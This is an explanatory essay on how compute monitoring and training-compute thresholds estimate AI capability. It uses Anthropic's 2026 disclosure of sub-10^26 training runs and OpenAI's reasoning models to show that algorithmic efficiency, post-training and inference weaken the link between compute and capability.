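# The Weakening Link Between AI Training Infrastructure and Model Capability

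## What compute monitoring observes and what it infers

Compute monitoring means tracking the chips, data centers and large training runs that produce advanced artificial intelligence, to learn who is building what. "Compute" means computing power. To train a large AI model, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and the program changes those numbers slightly at each step. This takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months. The chips are expensive and hard to make, and only a handful of companies supply them. Finding out who has the hardware is therefore a first step in identifying which organizations might soon have a very capable model.

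Since 2023, the European Union, the United States and California have all adopted rules based on training compute, though the US federal rule is no longer in force. Governments want to know what a model can do, but they can count only hardware and arithmetic operations. Inferring capability from these counts takes several steps, some much more reliable than others.

### Why chips

AI development depends on three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute) and the people who combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties.

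Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-center chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits and a large power connection. Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same chip at the same moment. A published algorithm has neither property. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

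Third, compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up each one's speed, whereas talent has no comparable unit. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so a government that wants to trace chips has few firms to ask. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centers.

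Sastry and colleagues also rated the other inputs on the same properties, and then the finished product:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

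The most useful comparison is between the first and last columns, because compute is much easier to find and count than a trained model.

Monitoring chips is useful only if chips have a substantial effect on capability. The evidence that they do comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developer adds compute, data and parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). The error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by roughly the same proportion. Developers have relied on this pattern and spent heavily on compute. The compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. That was much faster than chips got cheaper, so most of the growth came from buying more of them.

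### The stages of a model's life

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Everything after it is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Training produces a file of numbers called the weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running the model is called inference. One copy needs far fewer chips to run than the model needed for training, but a popular service runs many copies at once. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90 percent of its machine-learning work.

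Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is an addition or multiplication. The total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has traveled; the chip's speed would then be the speedometer reading.

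Capability must be measured separately from compute, and a common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organization Epoch AI. It combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI works out which tests are harder by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the hard ones. The units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives two anchor points, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at its medium setting. Because the score does not use compute, it can independently check capability estimates inferred from hardware.

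### From chips to capability, step by step

An observer may learn from sales records, customs data and satellite images that, say, 30,000 chips have gone to one site, and infer that they form a cluster, wired together tightly enough to work as one machine. This is usually a fair guess, though most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware and look much the same from above. An owner could also put the machines underground or inside some other industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues raise that possibility but add that nobody had yet demonstrated it for an AI supercomputer. The observer also assumes that a big training run has to happen in one place.

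The observer then infers that the cluster is training a model. From outside, the observer can see only that the building draws power and gives off heat, which is also true of a building full of chips that answer chatbot questions. Network traffic helps a little, because a cluster that serves customers exchanges data with the internet all day, while a training cluster mostly reads data from its own storage. Cloud companies can see much more, since their billing systems already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using signals of this kind identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work, and no published study gives the false alarm rate for detection by power use alone.

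Next, the observer attributes the run to a developer. The data center's owner is often a different company, because most AI developers rent their chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The cloud provider has a record of who its customer claims to be, and "know your customer" rules modeled on those in banking would require it to verify that identity. But a customer rejected by one provider can go to another, or split the job among several, and no provider sees the others' records.

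In the last step, the observer infers what the model can do from the size of the training run. The observer rarely measures that size directly. Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Even with an exact figure, the observer has to assume that compute turns into capability at a known rate. Scaling laws predict a model's average error on text, but they are less reliable for particular skills, which can improve suddenly. The rate also changes whenever somebody finds a better way to train. Better satellites, chip registries and inspections would strengthen the earlier steps, but not this inference from compute to capability.

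### How many operations, how many chips

A simple formula gives the size of a run:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the six by counting the operations each parameter takes part in per token. Passing a token forward through the model takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. The formula leaves out some work that depends on the length of the text, but this work is small for large models. N counts only the parameters used for each token because many recent models send each token through only part of the model, and the unused parameters add no operations.

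Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The European Commission (2025) does the same calculation for several unnamed small models in its guidelines on the EU's AI law, and two of its examples show that a model's size is a poor guide to the compute used to train it. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A model with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23, nearly twice as many, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion.

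The European Commission also gives a formula for someone who knows the hardware but not the model. It multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. That fraction is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations per second. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta achieved 380 to 430 trillion per chip while training its largest model on up to 16,000 H100s. A realistic round figure is therefore 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations per second per chip.

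Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one such chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations in that time. Dividing a run's total operations by this figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in ninety days. The power figures below assume 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight chips and leave out cooling and networking.

| Training compute | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
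| 10^24 operations | about 320 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | about 3,200 | 4 megawatts |
| 1.2 × 10^25 operations (the example above) | about 3,900 | 5 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | about 32,000 | 41 megawatts |

A developer with patience can use fewer chips: 16,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about six months.

According to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so the run cannot have exceeded roughly 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak, the total was about 2.6 × 10^25. An observer who knew only the chips and the dates would have been unsure of the total by a factor of two or three, but would still have placed it correctly between 10^25 and 10^26, which is precise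 enough for rules that work in powers of ten.

A run of 10^24 operations, at the bottom of the range, needs 40 servers. They would fit in a corner of an ordinary data center, and someone looking at the building from outside could not distinguish them from its other equipment.

### Where the law draws lines

Several rules attach duties to a particular amount of compute. The main ones so far:

- The EU generally counts a model as general-purpose, with duties of documentation, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarizes.
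- The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.
- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
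- The same order required companies to report any cluster in a single data center capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed could complete a run of 10^26 in under twelve days.
- California's Senate Bill 1047 set its line at 10^26 operations together with a compute cost above $100 million, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, also uses 10^26.

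In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, at almost no cost, and the thresholds affect few small firms because most cannot afford such large training runs. Tests of the model itself then determine what precautions it needs. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, objected in 2024 that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms make a fixed threshold less effective, but answer that regulators can update it and add other measures. That answer is reasonable as long as the threshold loses effectiveness slowly. Tests can clear harmless models that exceed the threshold, but a dangerous model that falls below it would not be tested.

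### Two ways to be wrong

Some monitoring failures occur because inspectors can't see all the chips a developer is using, as when it spreads a training run over many sites or rents chips in another country under another name. Two other kinds of failure would remain even if an inspector could see every chip in the world.

An inspector can count training operations correctly and still underestimate a model's capability, because the same capability comes to need less hardware over time. Better algorithms and post-training both reduce the hardware needed. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, but they cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Specialization also reduces the hardware needed. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein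 shapes, outperformed people at its task using fewer than 10^23 operations.

Sastry and colleagues anticipated this and argued that although any given level of capability takes less compute over time, the frontier keeps moving, so whoever wants the best model will still need the biggest cluster. That reply has some force if a government wants to know who is ahead. It has very little if the government wants to know who can build a model that helps to design a pathogen, because such a model is just as dangerous when a better one exists. Even the claim about the frontier looks weaker than it did in 2024, now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026.

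The other failure occurs when a capability spreads after training. An inspector may have correctly identified the cluster, the training run, the developer and even the model's test score. If the developer then publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, organizations that never owned a large cluster can have the same model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and a small model needs far fewer. The new holders can also alter the model. In 2023, researchers with one chip and $200 removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released.

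The two failures call for different remedies. When training takes less compute, a regulator can lower the threshold, which means monitoring many more and much smaller runs, or it can test models directly. Neither step recovers weights that have already left the developer's control. Preventing that depends entirely on how well the developer guards the weights and whether it decides to publish them.

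## Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations

Anthropic disclosed its training compute, a figure AI companies normally keep secret, on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The essay responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI developers adopt common limits based on how well their models predict text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, considered this measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He thought total training compute was a much worse measure of capability, and he gave the figure to explain why.

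Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, gave the same figure on X and added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run of 10^26 operations would occupy a large cluster of about 32,000 H100 chips for ninety days. A government that looked only for runs above this size would have missed most of the models that one of the two or three leading developers released that year.

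### What the figure covers

Anthropic did not publish a total for any model, name the models that fell below 10^26 operations, or explain how it counts operations. But McCandlish said on X that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. If the figure excluded post-training, a developer could keep pretraining small, use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, and still report a low number.

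Other work is harder to assign to a single model. Developers test many ideas in small runs before the main one and abandon some large runs partway. They can also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* raises the question of whether the smaller model's total should include the operations that trained the larger one. Anthropic has not said which of this work it counts, and a model that totals 8 × 10^25 operations by one method could exceed 10^26 by another.

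The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the statement would still be true if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, had taken more than 10^26 operations. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. On his reading, the models below 10^26 are smaller ones that were ahead when they came out, such as some of the Opus 4 series. He also suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly on the predictions of the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could have taken fewer than 10^26 operations and still have gained some of its capability from a training run that took more.

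The disclosure is good evidence that a developer can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. It is much weaker evidence about the strongest model of December 2026, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Fable 5.2 was trained with fewer operations than that.

### What outsiders had estimated

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, put the largest training runs at probably more than 10^26 operations. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, since those runs may belong to other developers or to the minority of Claude models. Nesov's own estimate fared worse. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after the disclosure he worked out which of his assumptions might have been wrong. His assumptions for both guesses fit the formula C ≈ 6ND:

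| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations (6 × N × D) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100 chips | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |

A smaller model and less text per parameter lower the total about fourfold, from well above the threshold to just below it. Nesov had started from the price customers pay to use the models and the chips Anthropic could plausibly devote to training, but an outsider can't determine the number of training tokens from either. The GPT-4 estimate in the previous section was closer, but it relied on a leak. Without one, Nesov's careful estimate was off by a factor of four or more and fell on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

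### Where the savings come from

A developer can reduce the operation count in the formula either by using fewer parameters for each token (a smaller N) or by training on fewer tokens (a smaller D). Some other savings leave the count unchanged and reduce only the number of chips or the time they run.

Sparse models reduce N. In the usual design, the mixture of experts, many layers contain a set of small networks (the experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. Nesov assumes that the Opus 4 models use one eighth of their parameters at a time. With 450 billion in use, the whole model would have 3.6 trillion, and using all of them for every token would take eight times as many operations. The saving is less than eightfold, however, because a sparse model is usually weaker than a dense model of the same total size. Sparsity also doesn't reduce storage. At two bytes each, the parameters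 alone would take up 7.2 terabytes, the full memory of ninety H100s.

Better data reduces D. Much of the text on the web is duplicated, garbled or empty of content, so a developer who filters it well can reach the same capability with fewer tokens. Outsiders are unlikely to see how good a developer's data is. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives an example of how large such hidden differences can be. Gopher, a model that DeepMind built in 2021, matched two later families of open models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of commonsense sentence completion, using about a tenth of the compute. DeepMind had described no algorithm that would obviously explain the gap. Better data is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't confirm it.

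A training recipe is everything a developer decides about how the run proceeds. One part is the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. According to the same comment, a developer who switches to Muon, a recent optimizer, could reach the same result with about half the operations. Another part is the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 operations. In 2022 DeepMind used a similar amount, about 6 × 10^23, to train Chinchilla. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it was clearly better. DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

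Training with lower-precision arithmetic is faster but takes the same number of operations. A computer can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the numbers take up half the memory. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, the speed advantage is 4.4-fold, by Nesov's figures. His revised guess cut the operations fourfold but the chips only by half because it assumes Anthropic used the slower 16-bit format. A threshold that counts operations treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same, so two developers could run identical clusters for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

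### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. The standard historical estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two text-prediction tests and fitted a scaling law that also allowed for the date, which let them separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates this as a 2.83-fold fall each year and a 22,000-fold fall in total. The uncertainty is considerable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

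Text prediction is only a proxy for what a model can do, so Ho and another group of researchers repeated the exercise with capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. This figure would be expected to be higher than the one for text prediction, because the scores also reflect gains from post-training, which text-prediction tests leave out. The researchers checked their estimate by directly comparing models that had reached the same score at different times, and the results varied very widely.

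Published estimates differ by far more than these two do. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, found figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest come from measuring how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier one on benchmarks. Part of that fall in compute may come from copying a stronger model's answers or from training toward the tests, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. But catching up is the right thing to measure for a government that wants to know when others will be able to match a particular model, whatever methods they use.

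If the operations needed for a capability fall by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years. At 3-fold a year, that is 1 ÷ 0.477, or 2.1 years. The table applies several yearly rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, using the previous section's figure of 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations per H100 in ninety days.

| Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall | Operations needed after two years | H100s for 90 days |
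|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 | about 8,000 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 900 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 9 |

A legislature that lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, thus gains between 1.3 and 2.1 years at the two middle rates before it would have to lower the threshold again. If this trend continued until a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably be hopeless, according to Barnett.

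### Gains that depend on scale

A saving discovered on a huge cluster often doesn't carry over to a small one, though the lower rows of the table assume it does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an attempt to account for the 22,000-fold gain innovation by innovation. The researchers took innovations from the period and removed them one at a time from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

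They then compared designs at several sizes and found that much of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a modest advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, in small runs, and the advantage grew with the size of the run. They estimated by extrapolation that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to transformers and from Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. Meanwhile, the compute used for notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. Some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas therefore came from applying a couple of older ones at larger scales, where they helped more.

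Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates scale dependence with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A university group working at the smaller scale would gain little by copying the design. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's compute should lose much less of the benefit, because a tenfold gap in scale is small next to the hundred-thousandfold gap in Davidson's example. Scale dependence is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that nine chips will ever do the work of 32,000 than to doubt that 3,600 will.

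It also matters less for companies' own measurements. Davidson expects companies to compare algorithms every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time, so most of the progress they see would be real improvement rather than a side effect of larger runs.

### Whether older rates still hold

The study of text prediction ends in 2023, and there are signs that progress has sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a more recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR estimated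 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

Neither result is a rate of algorithmic efficiency, because a capability score can rise faster when a developer uses more compute, finds better methods, or both. But a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said that gains in compute efficiency were a very large part of the speedup, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan's disclosure is consistent with that, since Anthropic's models improved quickly while most of its runs stayed below 10^26 operations. The sixfold estimate from 2025 may therefore be too low for 2026. Outsiders can't calculate a better one from public information, because Anthropic redacted most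 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Who benefits from efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training helps the largest developers as well as small ones. They distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach any given capability, from a performance effect, in which every developer gets more capability from the compute it already has.

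Suppose a leading developer can spend 10^26 operations on a model and a smaller rival can spend 10^25. If efficiency then improves tenfold, the rival can build what the leader built before, but the leader can build a model that would previously have taken 10^27 operations, so the gap between them is still tenfold. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the developers with the most compute and spread later. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should concentrate on what the largest developers find and use the interval to prepare defenses. In this example, the interval is the time efficiency takes to improve tenfold, which is 2.1 years if it improves 3-fold a year and 1.3 years if it improves 6-fold a year.

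The example assumes that everybody learns the better methods at once, which Anthropic tries to prevent. McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, IT之家 reports, although he has no access to their figures. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also defended the redactions in METR's report, arguing in part that details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A company that bought 32,000 H100s tomorrow would therefore lack the data and methods to train a frontier Claude model in ninety days.

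However, secrets of this kind leak, and other developers can work some of them out with little or no leaking. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. A developer a few months behind can adopt efficiency gains that the leaders have proved and skip the experiments that failed. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers about 6 to 7 months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without any such help. That help also includes training on American models' answers and other kinds of borrowing, so efficiency gains account for only part of the difference. The access effect therefore occurs after a delay that depends on how well the leaders keep their methods secret.

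The performance effect is harder to reconcile with the disclosure. If large developers turn efficiency into more capability by putting all their compute into the biggest run they can manage, the frontier models should be the ones that used the most training compute. Yet Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs that several other companies could have carried out. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that even a developer that put no limit on the speed of its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations.

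In the same passage, Kaplan called compute perhaps still the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent because a company's total compute is different from the compute used in its final training run. Researchers need chips to test hundreds of ideas before they find one that halves the compute needed for training, and more chips to generate synthetic data. The total for the finished model need not include the failed experiments. A company with a large stock of chips can use it to discover better methods, then train an outstanding model on a small part of it.

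The final training run must also share chips with a company's other work. Transformer cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10^27 operations. By another estimate, serving users took up 44 percent of the company's compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. A modest training total may therefore reflect a decision to use scarce chips elsewhere as well as an advance in method.

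The performance effect still holds, but counting operations in single training runs is a poor way to observe it. The developers with the most chips still reach new capabilities first, and a government that tracks who owns or rents large numbers of chips would still identify them. But it could miss their best models if it waits for a run to cross 10^26 operations.

This may be a pause. Nesov guesses that Fable 5, released in June 2026, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since then would reach the same capability with about 10^26. He also expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, both effects would be at work much as Pilz, Heim and Brown described them, with the old capability needing a third as many operations while the leader moves on to a run five times larger. If Kaplan's scenario comes true instead, the largest runs will stop growing,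 and training totals will be of very little use for judging who is ahead. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks progress may keep accelerating even without much larger runs, as AI systems take over more of the research into algorithms.

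## GPT-4o, o1 and o3: capability added after pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 within about a year of each other, in 2024 and 2025. All three predict text about equally well, so by the usual measure their pretraining was about equally good. On Anthropic's internal capability index, they score 127, 142.5 and 149, respectively. Most of that improvement came after pretraining, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 further with reinforcement learning and both models use much more computation for each answer.

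Of these two sources of capability, only reinforcement learning adds to a model's training compute. Working longer at run time uses inference compute, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

### From a pretrained model to a reasoning model

GPT-4o answers almost immediately, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which first write out a chain of thought, a long text in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start over. To make a reasoning model, a developer gives a pretrained model tasks that a program can mark, such as math problems with known answers or coding jobs with tests. The model attempts each task many times, and the program checks only the result. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. Over many rounds, the model learns methods that tend to produce right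 answers, without anyone having specified those methods.

The same method works for tasks other than math and code if someone builds an environment where the model can practice. For example, to teach a model to use banking websites, trainers build simulated versions that cover almost every step a customer might take (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

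Models learn slowly from reinforcement learning. Pretraining shows the model the right token after each prediction, but in reinforcement learning the model may generate tens of thousands of tokens before learning only whether it succeeded. The blogger dwarkesh compares the two in bits of information in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*. If the model gave the right token a probability p, pretraining teaches it −log₂(p) bits. An attempt that succeeds with probability p teaches it at most −p log₂(p) − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

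| Chance of being right | Pretraining, bits per token | Reinforcement learning, bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

A model that almost always fails therefore learns almost nothing from its attempts, however many chips the developer uses. Pretraining has to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes. OpenAI's history fits this. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the Pachocki essay that prompted Kaplan's disclosure, GPT-4 could already reason well in writing, which led the company to train for that skill deliberately.

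Developers rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, so its current share of all training compute is hard to estimate. The best public evidence from 2026 is indirect. In February, Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, told Kantrowitz that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure covers one supplier's jobs, and the share of compute could be very different. Scale's Chetan Rane added that reinforcement learning needs much more compute than earlier kinds of training because each attempt takes so many calculations.

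### Longer working at run time

After training, a reasoning model can use more or less compute on a question. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a chain of thought a hundred times as long takes roughly a hundred times as much compute.

The charts that OpenAI published with o1 show how this effort affects accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. With about a hundred times more inference compute, o1's accuracy rose from roughly 20 percent to 80 percent. A second chart covers a similar hundredfold range of reinforcement learning compute, and its line is half as steep. If both lines continued straight, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to get the improvement that a user gets from a hundred times more inference. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the charts, so outsiders can read only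 the ratios. The two gains also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought.

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos warned in 2025 that extra inference could serve as a legal loophole, since a developer could train less, stay below a compute threshold and make up the difference at run time. Take the model from the first section, with 100 billion parameters in use and 20 trillion training tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the developer trains it on a tenth of the text, and that the weaker model gives equally good answers if it writes 10,000 tokens for each instead of 1,000. (That exchange rate is an assumption. Real ones vary by task, and on some tasks no amount of extra working makes up for weak training.)

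- Training saved: 1.2 × 10^25 − 1.2 × 10^24 = 1.08 × 10^25 operations
- Extra cost of each answer: 9,000 tokens × 2 × 10^11 operations = 1.8 × 10^15 operations
- Answers before the extra cost uses up the saving: 1.08 × 10^25 ÷ 1.8 × 10^15 = 6 billion

A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach 6 billion answers in six days, so a large company gains little from trading training compute for extra inference. A group that wanted only a million answers would gain a great deal. Its extra inference would take 1.8 × 10^21 operations, less than one H100 can perform in ninety days, and its training run would drop from just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations to far below it.

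### What the loss figures can separate

OpenAI measures pretraining loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, a loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.904, or about 2.5. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens.

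In his December 2026 essay, Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve by pretraining a larger model. Its loss is 0.028 below GPT-4o's, which is more than a year's progress at the rate of 0.022 a year that *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) gives for 2022 to early 2026. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points on the index, while o1 gained 15.5 with no change in loss. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, yet they score 130, 133 and 140.

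Capability rises from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 while the quality of text prediction stays constant, so pretraining loss alone does not determine what a model can do. The comparison can't show how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning and how much from working longer on each answer, because o1 and o3 had both advantages over GPT-4o. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to limit every model to the same number of tokens per answer and then raise the limit step by step.

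Some of the gain may also have come from the pretraining of a different model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but did not release it. Anthropic reportedly used it instead to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, in the same way. If so, GPT-4.5's better pretraining may have contributed to the scores of models whose own loss did not change.

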